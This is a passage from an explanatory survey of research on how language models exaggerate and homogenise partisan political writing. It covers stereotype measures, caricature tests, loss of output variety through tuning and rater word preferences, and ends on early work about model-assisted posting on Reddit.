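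Münker and colleagues grouped the replies by meaning and scored how closely the spread of generated replies across the groups matched that of human replies, with 1 being a perfect match. The ordinary model scored 0.90 in English and 0.80 in German. After further training on 5,000 real examples, which took under two hours on one graphics processor, it scored 0.96 and 0.97. A small amount of training can therefore remove some of the mismatch, at least for a small model and this kind of reply. Pagan and colleagues got less consistent results, and found that further training made some models' replies easier to detect as generated.

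The ordinary Qwen model also covered a wider range of topics than the human users did, and its replies were more positive, so its mismatch with people was not simply a loss of variety. A model can cover more topics than people do and still repeat the same few phrases within each one. Measuring that would require counting repeated phrases separately for each topic, which neither LogTTR nor the grouping by meaning does.

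## When a real group difference becomes a stereotype

Democrats and Republicans do write differently, so a model that gives them different words isn't necessarily stereotyping them. If real Democrats mention justice more often than real Republicans do, accurate imitations should show the same difference. The models that overused party hashtags exaggerated a difference that does exist. Identifying a stereotype therefore requires a way to tell a real difference from an exaggerated one.

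### Typical of a group, but rare in it

Suppose that 4% of Democrats who post about the Elm Street polling place use the slogan "Open every door", compared with 0.2% of Republicans. The slogan is 20 times as common among the Democrats, so if equal numbers from each party are posting, a reader who sees it can be 95% sure that a Democrat wrote it. But it is a poor description of what the Democrats write, because 96% of them never use it.

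Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built an account of stereotyping on this distinction. Following Kahneman and Tversky, they call a trait representative of a group when it has a high likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

One proposed explanation for stereotypes is that a group's representative traits, those that most distinguish it from other groups, come to mind first, so people overestimate how common those traits are. For example, many people picture Florida's residents as elderly, although only about 17% of them are over 65. That is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States.

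In one version of the account, a person estimates each trait's share by multiplying its true share by its likelihood ratio raised to the power θ, then rescaling the results to total 100%. When θ is 0, the estimate is accurate. For the slogan, a θ of 0.5 raises the estimated share of Democrats who use it from 4% to 16%, and a θ of 1 raises it to 46%. The belief still contains what psychologists call a kernel of truth, because Democrats do use the slogan more.

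A stereotype depends on the comparison group as well as the group itself. Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mixture of colours, 35% of participants wrongly picked green as the girls' most common colour. When the boys wore blue instead of green, the figure rose to 46%, even though the girls' shirts were the same.

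Stereotypes formed this way can be fairly accurate, as "Swedes are blond" is, because blond hair is both distinctive of Swedes and common among them. The worst errors occur when two groups are similar and differ mainly in something rare, as with the slogan. American partisans differ greatly on some questions and hardly at all on others, so the same exaggeration could do little harm on one topic and a lot on another.

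### Measuring the exaggeration

For opinions on a numbered scale, Bordalo and colleagues derive a simple formula for the position that someone will attribute to a group:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own mean − γ × other side's mean

Here "own" refers to the group being judged, and γ (gamma) measures exaggeration. The prediction is accurate when γ is 0 and moves away from the other side when γ is positive. Suppose Republicans average 4.8 and Democrats 3.0 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more conservative. With a γ of 0.44, the predicted Republican mean is 1.44 × 4.8 − 0.44 × 3.0 = 5.6.

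| γ | Predicted Republicans | Predicted Democrats | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.44 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.89 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ because both groups move. The middle value of γ is an average for people guessing the parties' positions, and the last is one for GPT-4. The formula is an approximation for groups that differ only slightly, and it fails for large values. For example, a γ of 1.66, which two models reached, would put these Republicans at 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7.

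People consistently exaggerate political differences. Bordalo and colleagues compared actual and believed positions in 111 cases from a moral questionnaire and several decades of the American National Election Studies (ANES). The believed gap was larger than the real one in 109 of them, by an average of 0.62 points.

The account also predicts that people will exaggerate most when a group's most distinctive answers are rare within the group. Two items from the moral questionnaire illustrate this. Conservatives' most common response to "It can never be right to kill a human being" was strong disagreement, which was also the response that most distinguished them from liberals. Participants' beliefs about the average conservative were off by only 0.09 points. On the moral relevance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable, few conservatives gave the answers that most distinguished them from liberals,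 and participants' beliefs were off by 1.06 points.

### Where models place the parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to six models. It used ten ANES questions on subjects such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion, nine with seven-point scales and one with a four-point scale. Democrats and Republicans in the survey had placed themselves on each scale and guessed where the two parties stood. The researchers asked each model to place the parties too, repeating the questions 20 times. They ran a similar test with a moral values questionnaire answered by 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans, but had no human guesses to compare with the models' answers.

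| Who placed the parties | γ, ANES questions | Standard deviation | γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 | 0.45 |

On average, every model exaggerated more than people did on the ANES questions, but the results varied widely between issues. Llama 2's γ ranged from −1.14 on the rights of people accused of crimes to 4.18 on women's rights. On the moral questionnaire, Llama 2 was almost accurate on average, while Llama 3 had a negative γ, which means it typically understated the difference.

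Part of the variation comes from the formula, which divides a model's error by the true gap between the parties. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats placed themselves only about 0.27 points apart, so a guess that was 0.91 points too conservative gave the survey respondents a γ of 3.26. That issue and abortion account for the respondents' whole average, since their mean γ on the other eight issues was about zero, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4.

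The published γ values also appear to reflect only the placements of the Republican Party, since those placements alone reproduce the values, and so to leave out GPT-4's larger error. In a separate check, GPT-4 placed the Republican Party an average of 0.46 points to the right of Republicans' own answers, and the Democratic Party 1.46 points to the left of Democrats' answers. Comparing the full gaps between the two sides avoids both problems. Across the ten questions, Democrats and Republicans placed themselves 1.1 points apart on average. Survey respondents placed the parties 1.5 points apart, and GPT-4 placed them about 3.0 points apart.

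Two features of the comparison may make the models look worse than they are. First, party members placed themselves, while the models placed the party, and a party's politicians and platform may be further from the centre than its average voter. This can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did, because the survey respondents also placed the party. Second, the survey answers come from many different years, while the question given to the models didn't specify a year. If the parties have moved apart since the earlier surveys, a model describing the recent parties would appear to exaggerate compared with respondents describing the parties of their own time.

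The study supports only the claim that these six models, all now old, tended to exaggerate party differences even when they just had to choose a number. Placing a party on a scale is a different task from writing a post. A model could put the Republican Party at 6.4 and still write varied, detailed posts as a Republican voter, or place both parties correctly and repeat the same slogan in every post.

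### Did warnings reduce the effect?

Jeoung and colleagues tried three remedies. One added a warning about overestimating representative traits, another asked the model to give reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They scored the results with a different measure, κ (kappa):

κ = highest likelihood ratio in the model's answers / true share of the group giving that answer

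On the ANES questions, GPT-4's average κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, to 33 with a request for reasons and to 25 after revision. It also fell for Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Qwen2.5's κ hardly changed, and Llama 3's rose from 11 to 17 with the warning but fell to 9 with a request for reasons.

The large size of these reductions may come mostly from how many times the researchers asked the question. On the scale from liberal to conservative, GPT-4 placed the Republican Party at 6 in all 20 runs and never placed the Democratic Party there. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the likelihood ratio was (20 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 21. About 37% of Republicans placed themselves at 6, so κ was 21 / 0.37, or about 57. If GPT-4 had given the same answers in only five runs, the ratio would have been 6 and κ about 16.

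In the study, κ was 57 without a remedy and 16 with either the warning or the request for reasons. On five of the ten questions, asking for reasons reduced GPT-4's κ by a factor of 3.5, which is exactly 21 / 6. The most likely explanation is that the researchers ran each remedy five times and GPT-4's answers to those questions did not change.

κ also measures exaggeration poorly. Llama 2 placed the Republican Party at 5 every time on the same scale, very close to Republicans' true average of 5.11, and received a κ of 84. GPT-4, which was almost a full point too high, received 57. Asking for a revision may have worked better, since GPT-4's κ on this question after revision is the value that five answers of 5 would produce. Calculating γ for the revised answers, with the same number of runs in every condition, would settle how much the remedies help.

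### Testing texts for caricature

Posts have no position on a seven-point scale, so *CoMPosT* scores them another way, using a definition of caricature from the study of drawings. A caricature must individuate its subject, so that people can tell who it depicts, and exaggerate the features that set the subject apart. A drawing that gives a politician a random nose isn't a caricature because it doesn't individuate him or her, and neither is an accurate portrait, because it exaggerates nothing.

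To test GPT-4's imitation of a conservative discussing health, the researchers had it write three sets of 100 comments. It wrote the first as "a conservative person" commenting on health, the second as "a person" commenting on health, and the third as "a conservative person" with no topic given. They measured individuation by training a classifier to tell the first set from the second. If the classifier did no better than chance, the imitation could not be a caricature.

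To measure exaggeration, they found the words that best separated the conservative with no topic from the person writing about health, using the z-score method of Monroe and colleagues. Typical words for GPT-4's conservatives included "values", "traditional" and "limited", while those for its liberals included "equal", "rights" and "justice". Software turned the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The difference between the two sets' averages gave a direction running from the topic to the persona, and the researchers measured how closely each set of comments matched it:

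exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) / (persona with no topic − person on topic)

If the three matches were 0.34 for the conservative on health, 0.10 for the person on health and 0.50 for the conservative with no topic, the score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the comments resemble anyone's comments on health, and a score of 1 means that they resemble what the model writes for a conservative when it is given no topic.

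When GPT-4 wrote online forum comments as 14 different personas, its imitations of conservatives were among the most exaggerated. Exaggeration fell steadily as topics narrowed from general ones such as "health" to specific questions. In a test with Twitter posts, Republican personas were exaggerated more than Democratic ones on average, and broad groups more than named public figures. A request for a conservative's post about "voting" should therefore produce more stock conservative language than a request for one about closing a particular fire hall.

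The method's main weakness is that it never compares the model's text with real people's writing. Real conservatives might also score 0.6 when they discuss health, in which case the imitation would be accurate. The model's default "person" may also have a political leaning. Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025), in *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, found that in Bengali, a persona with no stated politics gave responses closer to a left-wing persona's than to a right-wing one's. If the same is true in English, a conservative persona would differ more from the default than a liberal one would, and so could look more caricatured.

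### Comparisons with people, and later models

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how people from different racial groups describe themselves with how language models portray them. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with matching demographic details. The models relied on words that hardly appeared in people's own answers, such as "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). People of every race wrote more about work, time and the things they liked than the models did.

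The pattern fits the representativeness account well, since few people mention their heritage when describing an ordinary day. But the comparison was slightly uneven, because the prompts began by telling the model its race, as in "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the survey introduction told participants only that the study was about how people describe themselves. People might mention race more often if it were included in the question.

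*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared LLM-generated social networks with survey reports of how much contact people have with each party's supporters. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave both Democratic and Republican voters too much contact with their own side. If voters do mix more with their own side, this is a kernel-of-truth error, which exaggerates a real difference. The errors didn't disappear in larger models. However, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave Republicans too little contact with other Republicans.

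Models can also erase group differences. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), gpt-4o-mini assigned a liberal affiliation to 499 of 500 men and all 500 women. This is a serious distortion, but a single measure of "bias" would mix it with the opposite error of exaggerating group differences.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, deliberately made a model exaggerate partisan language. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republican text from Democratic text, then pushed the activity further along that direction as the model wrote. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with "the radical left" when pushed one way and "a champion of the working class" when pushed the other. Some completions also gained named politicians and quotations that Tam could not trace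 to them, so more partisan text does not always contain fewer names. The experiment shows that a model's wording can be made more partisan, but it does not measure how much models exaggerate without this intervention.

These studies are recent, but most of the models in them date from 2024. No study appears to have repeated the γ test or the full CoMPosT method on the leading models of late 2026.

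### A post that a real activist could have written

Suppose a model is asked to write a Democrat's post about the polling place and produces "They are silencing our voices. Open every door! #ProtectTheVote." An activist named Dana posted the same words an hour earlier. Dana meant them, so Dana's post isn't a stereotype. The wording alone therefore can't make the model's post a stereotype.

The answer under the representativeness test depends on the other posts. If 4% of real Democrats use the slogan, about 20 of 500 generated posts should contain it, and this could be one of them. If 230 contain it, the collection is a stereotype, even though a real person could have written each post. The result also depends on which group the posts are compared with. Among members of Dana's organisation, 60% might use the slogan, in which case 230 posts would be too few. A collection can therefore be a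 fair imitation of activists but a stereotype of Democratic voters, and a persona prompt that specifies only "Democrat" leaves unclear which group the model is imitating.

The CoMPosT test would probably classify the post as a caricature, because it is easy to distinguish from an ordinary person's comment on the closure and resembles what a model might write for a Democrat with no topic given. But Dana's post would get the same score, because the method scores only the words. Scoring a large sample of real Democrats' posts in the same way would show whether the model is exaggerating. It is if the real posts average 0.3 and the generated posts average 0.7. If both average 0.7, the model is reproducing the way Democrats write about the subject, including the slogans they use.

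Repetition alone is not enough for either test. If a model gave every Democrat a mother who rides the 14 bus, its posts would be compressed, monotonous and unrealistic. But they would not be a caricature if the model gave Republicans the same detail just as often, because the detail would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not help identify a Democrat.

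## Why models write this way

Gunjan and colleagues suggest that safety training, the mix of text in the training data and the style of the prompts they used may explain the wording of generated political posts. They call these hypotheses, and their study doesn't vary any of these factors separately. Better evidence comes from research that compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, or that changes what a prompt contains and measures the result. No study has traced the wording to a single cause.

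### Six possible causes

Someone who posts about the closure of the Elm Street polling place can draw on personal circumstances, such as a mother who votes there. A prompt that only describes the closure gives the model no such details. Any particular detail is then unlikely, because thousands of others would fit equally well, while words like "voters" and "democracy" suit almost every post. Missing details alone don't explain the generalities, however, because a model that predicted people's posts perfectly would invent personal details as often as real posts contain them. The model must also avoid making things up, or the software that selects its words must avoid unlikely ones. If this explanation is right, adding real details to the prompt should reduce the distortion.

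*CoMPosT* gives this explanation some support. GPT-4's imitations were less exaggerated on narrower topics, and when the researchers swapped the topics of their interview and forum tasks, the pattern of scores switched with them. A narrow question supplies more of a situation than a broad topic like "health" does, though it may also just leave less room for stock phrases.

Another possible cause is that outsiders write much of the text about partisans. Journalists, historians and opponents describe Republicans by what sets them apart from Democrats. A Republican complaining about a bus route seldom mentions being a Republican, so the words "Republican voter" probably appear mostly in outsiders' descriptions. A model prompted to write as a Republican voter may therefore imitate those descriptions. Hindsight could have a similar effect, since an account of January 6 written years later is more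 likely to discuss democracy than details such as which door someone stood beside. If this explanation is right, prompting a model with a user's own posts should produce a better imitation than prompting it with a party label.

Models may also favour typical wording more strongly than people do. The software that picks each token often makes likely tokens even likelier, and training after the base stage can shift the model's own probabilities in the same way. Common phrases then appear more often and rare ones disappear, whatever the subject.

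Preference training could also teach a model to overuse particular words, if raters tend to choose answers containing words that sound serious or well informed. In that case, a tuned model should overuse words that its base model doesn't, and people shown two otherwise similar texts should choose the one with those words.

Developers train models not to produce insults, slurs and threats. A model that avoids "Ortiz is an idiot" might express the same anger with a phrase like "an attack on our democracy". Its posts would then contain the formal language of conflict but not the rough speech. If the simplest version of this explanation is right, generated posts will be less toxic than observed ones for every event.

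Finally, the model may copy the style of its instructions. A prompt that mentions "the erosion of voting access" can lead to a post in the same formal register. If so, rewriting the prompt in plain words, with the same facts, should make the posts plainer.

| Possible cause | Would a base model show it too? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No situation in the prompt | Yes | Details of the event and the writer |
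| Outsiders' descriptions of partisans | Yes | The person's own posts instead of a label |
| Typical wording, from sampling | Yes | More random sampling |
| Typical wording, from later training | No | Further training on real posts |
| Words that raters reward | No | Different ratings |
| Safety training | No | Looser limits on rude language |
| Copied style | Yes | A plainer prompt |

Several of these causes could operate at once, so evidence for one of them isn't evidence against the rest.

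### Do slogans get extra weight in training?

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo and colleagues offer a different explanation for the overused hashtags. They write that models reduce their prediction errors by "giving extra weight to high-salience ideological tokens", such as slogans, because these tokens strongly predict the text around them. The standard training objective contains no such weighting. Training a base model means lowering its average loss:

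loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

The loss is averaged over all N tokens with equal weight, so a token in "#MAGA" counts as much as the word "the". Suppose 4% of tweets with a given opening end with #MAGA. If the model gives the hashtag a probability of 4%, its average loss on this choice is 0.168. At 1% the loss rises to 0.194, and at 40%, a tenfold overestimate, it rises to 0.527. The loss is lowest when the model matches the real frequency, so this kind of training penalizes overuse.

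Nudo and colleagues are right that a slogan helps predict the words near it. "Trump" becomes more likely after #MAGA, but this doesn't make the hashtag itself more common. Tweets about Trump in a prompt can also make #MAGA more likely, but only up to the rate at which it follows such tweets in the training data. The overuse must therefore have a further cause. The study can't show what that cause is because it compared models and prompts but not stages of training.

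Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a more general limit on how much the variety of a model's responses can differ from that of people's. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. If people choose equally among four complaints about the polling place, the collision probability is 25%. If a model makes one of the complaints 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, it is 52%. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest possible value. With an excess loss of 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

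The guarantee is weaker for posts than it sounds, because the excess loss adds up across tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 30-token post has an excess of 0.3, which allows a gap of up to 0.55. The experiments are more informative. Skobelev and colleagues further trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four collided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, the same models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some were more varied than people. Learning to predict text evidently doesn't have to make a model repetitive.

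These results apply to text that resembles the training data. Web pages rarely contain a request for a Republican voter's tweet followed by the tweet, so training on ordinary web text does little to correct a model's answers to such requests. Outsiders' descriptions of these voters and the later stages of training can therefore shape the answers.

### The loss of variety after tuning

The clearest account of those later stages comes from Olmo 3, the model family whose developers published every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of the model on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and programming to stories and questions about values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much those answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage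 of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Both full versions lost about two thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Think's example answers came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started Instruct's training from the already narrowed Think version, and Instruct regained some variety at that stage. Still, it helps explain why findings conflict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. If the examples have already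 narrowed a model's answers, as with Think, preference training has little variety left to remove.

Sampling can't account for these losses, because Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every version, but it does narrow the output of all of them. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to 0.6. Software applies the temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to total 100%. If four words have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 63%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The rarest word's probability falls by almost three quarters. Raising the temperature reduces coherence more than it increases novelty, according to research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).

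Preference training can have a similar effect, but a lasting one. Skobelev and colleagues describe earlier evidence of typicality bias, in which raters favour answers that a base model finds more likely, even among equally correct ones. They also give the formula for the model that preference training aims at:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability, the formula raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature, applied to whole answers.

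The formula also shows how training can make a model almost always write what a majority prefers. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a post about democracy or one about the number 14 bus, and 60% of raters prefer the one about democracy. If reward differences equal the log-odds of people's choices, as is usually assumed, the democracy post's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the democracy post by 58, so the model writes it 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this theoretical optimum, but *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites research showing that preference training can amplify dominant preferences. Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem, since the 60% majority would remain.

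In the Olmo experiment, the answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. When the Think version wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In politics, the same pattern would produce 16 posts that make the same complaint in different words, such as "silencing our voices", "muting the community" and "shutting citizens out". The loss of variety therefore explains repeated frames better than it explains repeated hashtags.

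Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. A post about a polling place has no single correct version, so removing errors could justify little narrowing there. Think's losses were among the largest on questions about values, at 78% on a test built from conversations about contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared. An automated judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which helps explain why developers accept the loss.

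### The words that raters prefer

A model's answers can become less varied without becoming more abstract, so to explain the vocabulary, researchers have looked for signs that tuning promotes particular words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, examined 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts. These words were far rarer in human abstracts, news and Wikipedia, which probably resemble the training data, and they weren't especially common in any national variety of English.

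The researchers then gave human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones to two versions of Llama 2, and scored how unpredictable the text was to each version. ChatGPT's abstracts scored lower than the human ones with the tuned version (0.89 against 1.05), but slightly higher with the base version (1.63 against 1.62). Since the two versions share an architecture, the difference suggests that tuning is part of the reason models write this way. An experiment with human readers was inconclusive, partly because the readers seemed wary of the word "delve".

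In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a stronger test. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model write the second halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first halves. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version used it four times. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it also used 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

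The largest increases are less reliable. "Nuanced" rose by 8,342%, but the base version's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. The tuned version had also learned from example answers and gone through safety training, so preference training is not the only difference between the two. Juzek and Ward consider these other steps unlikely causes of word overuse. However, training on example answers alone removed most of the variety in one Olmo version, which makes that step harder to dismiss.

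The second part of the study tested whether people prefer texts with more of the favoured words. Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, then selected 30 pairs of about 105 words each, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. People preferred the text with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of them.

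This difference is statistically significant if every rating counts as independent. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. A regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper tests that figure against zero. Against 50%, which would mean no preference, the z-score is about 1.5, which is not significant, so the preference may not hold for another set of abstracts.

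People chose the richer text only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this after the fact, and suggest that people may have learned to recognise and dislike the word.

By the formula above, with a β of 0.1, even a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured text by about 2.6. That is a substantial increase, but it is too small to explain why "underscore" became 29 times as common. Either raters in commercial training have stronger preferences than these participants, or training amplifies preferences more than this calculation assumes, or something else contributes. Commercial raters may well rely more on vocabulary. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure as one of the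 conditions that lead raters to judge by superficial features.

All the texts in these findings were scientific abstracts, so applying the findings to politics is an inference. A rater might prefer "a threat to our democracy" because, like "underscore", it sounds serious, or might dislike it as preachy. To test this directly, researchers could show people pairs of posts that make the same complaint about the same event, one with ideological vocabulary and one without, and ask which better answers a request for a political post.

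### Safety training and copied style

The nine-event data contradict the simple explanation that safety training makes posts less toxic, since ChatGPT's posts were more toxic than the observed ones for four of the events. Gunjan and colleagues propose that safety training has different effects on different subjects. That would fit almost any pattern, so it explains little until someone uses it to predict whether ChatGPT's posts about a new event will be more or less toxic than observed ones.

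A second clue is that models became more toxic when given a user's tweets. Nudo and colleagues suggest that real examples weaken the safety controls, but the models might simply have copied their tone. Giving base models the same prompts would help separate these explanations. If safety training normally suppresses rudeness, a base model should be ruder than its tuned version even without examples.

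Models copy grammatical patterns from the text before them. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examined 707 everyday English conversations in which models had replaced one of the speakers. It compared the base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models by counting how many of the patterns in a person's turn, such as an article followed by a noun, reappeared in the next reply. Base models reused 14% to 17% of the patterns and tuned models 19% to 26%. Every tuned model reused more than the human reply it replaced.

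Tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, so they had more chances to match the previous turn by accident. Once Eberstadt allowed for this, the tuned models' odds of reusing a pattern were about 40% lower than the base models'. Models therefore copy patterns before tuning, and tuning doesn't clearly make them copy more. All 16 models also chose words closer to the previous turn's than people did, although some of that similarity comes from staying on topic.

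These figures come from turns in conversations, not instructions to write posts, so they don't measure how much of a prompt's style ends up in political posts. But they make it plausible that formal prompts produced the measured tone of the posts about *Dobbs*. The chat format may also matter. Karouzos and colleagues cite research in which chat templates, the standard markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, themselves reduced variety.

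### A test on social media replies

The study by Pagan and colleagues comes closest to testing several explanations on political and social media text. It used a classifier to tell models' replies from people's, with lower accuracy indicating a closer resemblance. Of the nine open models, the four base models, from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families, resembled people most. The best prompts reduced the differences between models, but the base models' replies were still almost always the most humanlike. The clearest comparison is between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which began with the same training. Missing information and outsiders' descriptions would affect both versions, so neither can explain the gap between them.

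Two further results point to tuning as a cause. Training the models on real replies mainly helped the tuned ones and made some base models easier to distinguish from people. This would make sense if tuning had moved the models away from ordinary posts and the new training moved them part of the way back. On X, the number of hashtags was especially useful for distinguishing the tuned versions of Llama and Mistral from people. The classifier's results don't show whether these models used more or fewer hashtags than people, but the difference is consistent with the overuse found in the Nudo study.

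The effects of the prompts are harder to interpret. Describing the user made almost no difference, but the descriptions were GPT-4o's summaries of the user's past replies, and so were an outsider's account of the person. Including real replies helped more, but they supply the user's own words, some details of the user's life and a style to copy, so it's unclear which of these helped. A prompt that added the facts of an event without any examples of style would isolate the effect of missing information.

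Another result suggests that missing information does matter. The models wrote 20 replies to each message, and the researchers picked the one closest in meaning to the person's actual reply. On X, this raised the median similarity from 0.19 to 0.32. Choosing the best of 20 guesses always raises the score, but the size of the increase suggests that models can often write something close to the person's point but don't know which point the person will make.

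In the only size comparison available, the base Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did no better than the one with 8 billion. This counts against the idea that the models simply lack the ability. But both models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier could also distinguish the base models' replies from human ones. Replies from base Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were relatively hard for the classifier to recognise, yet they differed from human replies in more categories of topic and emotion than those of most other models. They were closer to human replies in style than in subject matter. The classifier could rely on word length or punctuation, so its accuracy doesn't measure ideological language.

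### Which explanations the evidence favours

The favoured explanation varies by feature of the posts. Training after the base stage is the best candidate for the abstract style and the narrow range of complaints. The Olmo results show variety being lost stage by stage, and Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned Llama overused nominalisations while its base version didn't. Neither study used political posts, but the replies that Pagan and colleagues collected suggest the same explanation. The relative influence of the example answers and the raters' choices probably varies by model. Some evidence suggests that raters reward particular words in scientific writing, but this hasn't been tested for political writing.

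The lack of a situation is the more likely cause of the missing names and details, because no change in tuning could supply facts such as Ortiz's vote or the 14 bus stopping short of the high school. Copying probably explains some of the differences in tone between events, and it can make either of the other causes look stronger than it is. Models may also have learned this language from outsiders' descriptions of partisans, which is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested directly. Olmo's training data is public, so researchers could check how often phrases like "Republican voter" introduce a Republican's own words.

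The evidence doesn't support the simple safety explanation or the claim that slogans get extra weight in training. There is still no good explanation for why models overuse hashtags, although clues from Llama and Mistral suggest that tuning is a cause.

One experiment could settle much of why models write this way. Researchers would ask a base model and its tuned version for posts about the same event, varying whether the prompt includes that day's local news, whether it gives a party label or a person's own posts, and whether it is formal or plain. They would count names, abstract words and slogans in each of the 16 combinations. If the base model wrote just as many slogans as the tuned one when given only a party label, outsiders' descriptions of the party would become the leading explanation for the slogans.

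## Political writing done with a model's help

Many political posts are written partly by a person and partly by a model. One person might draft a complaint about a polling place and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar. Another might supply three bullet points, and a third might paste in somebody's comment and ask for a reply. Each post expresses a real person's view, but a model chose some or most of the words. If models use the same stock vocabulary when they help people write, they could distort political debate even without fake accounts.

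### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, by Gavin Wang and colleagues, looks for such an effect in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and from the same six months a year earlier. To remove seasonal changes, they subtracted the change in comments after November 30, 2021 from the change after November 30, 2022.

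They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. They then labelled each author liberal, neutral or conservative by the average slant of the author's comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

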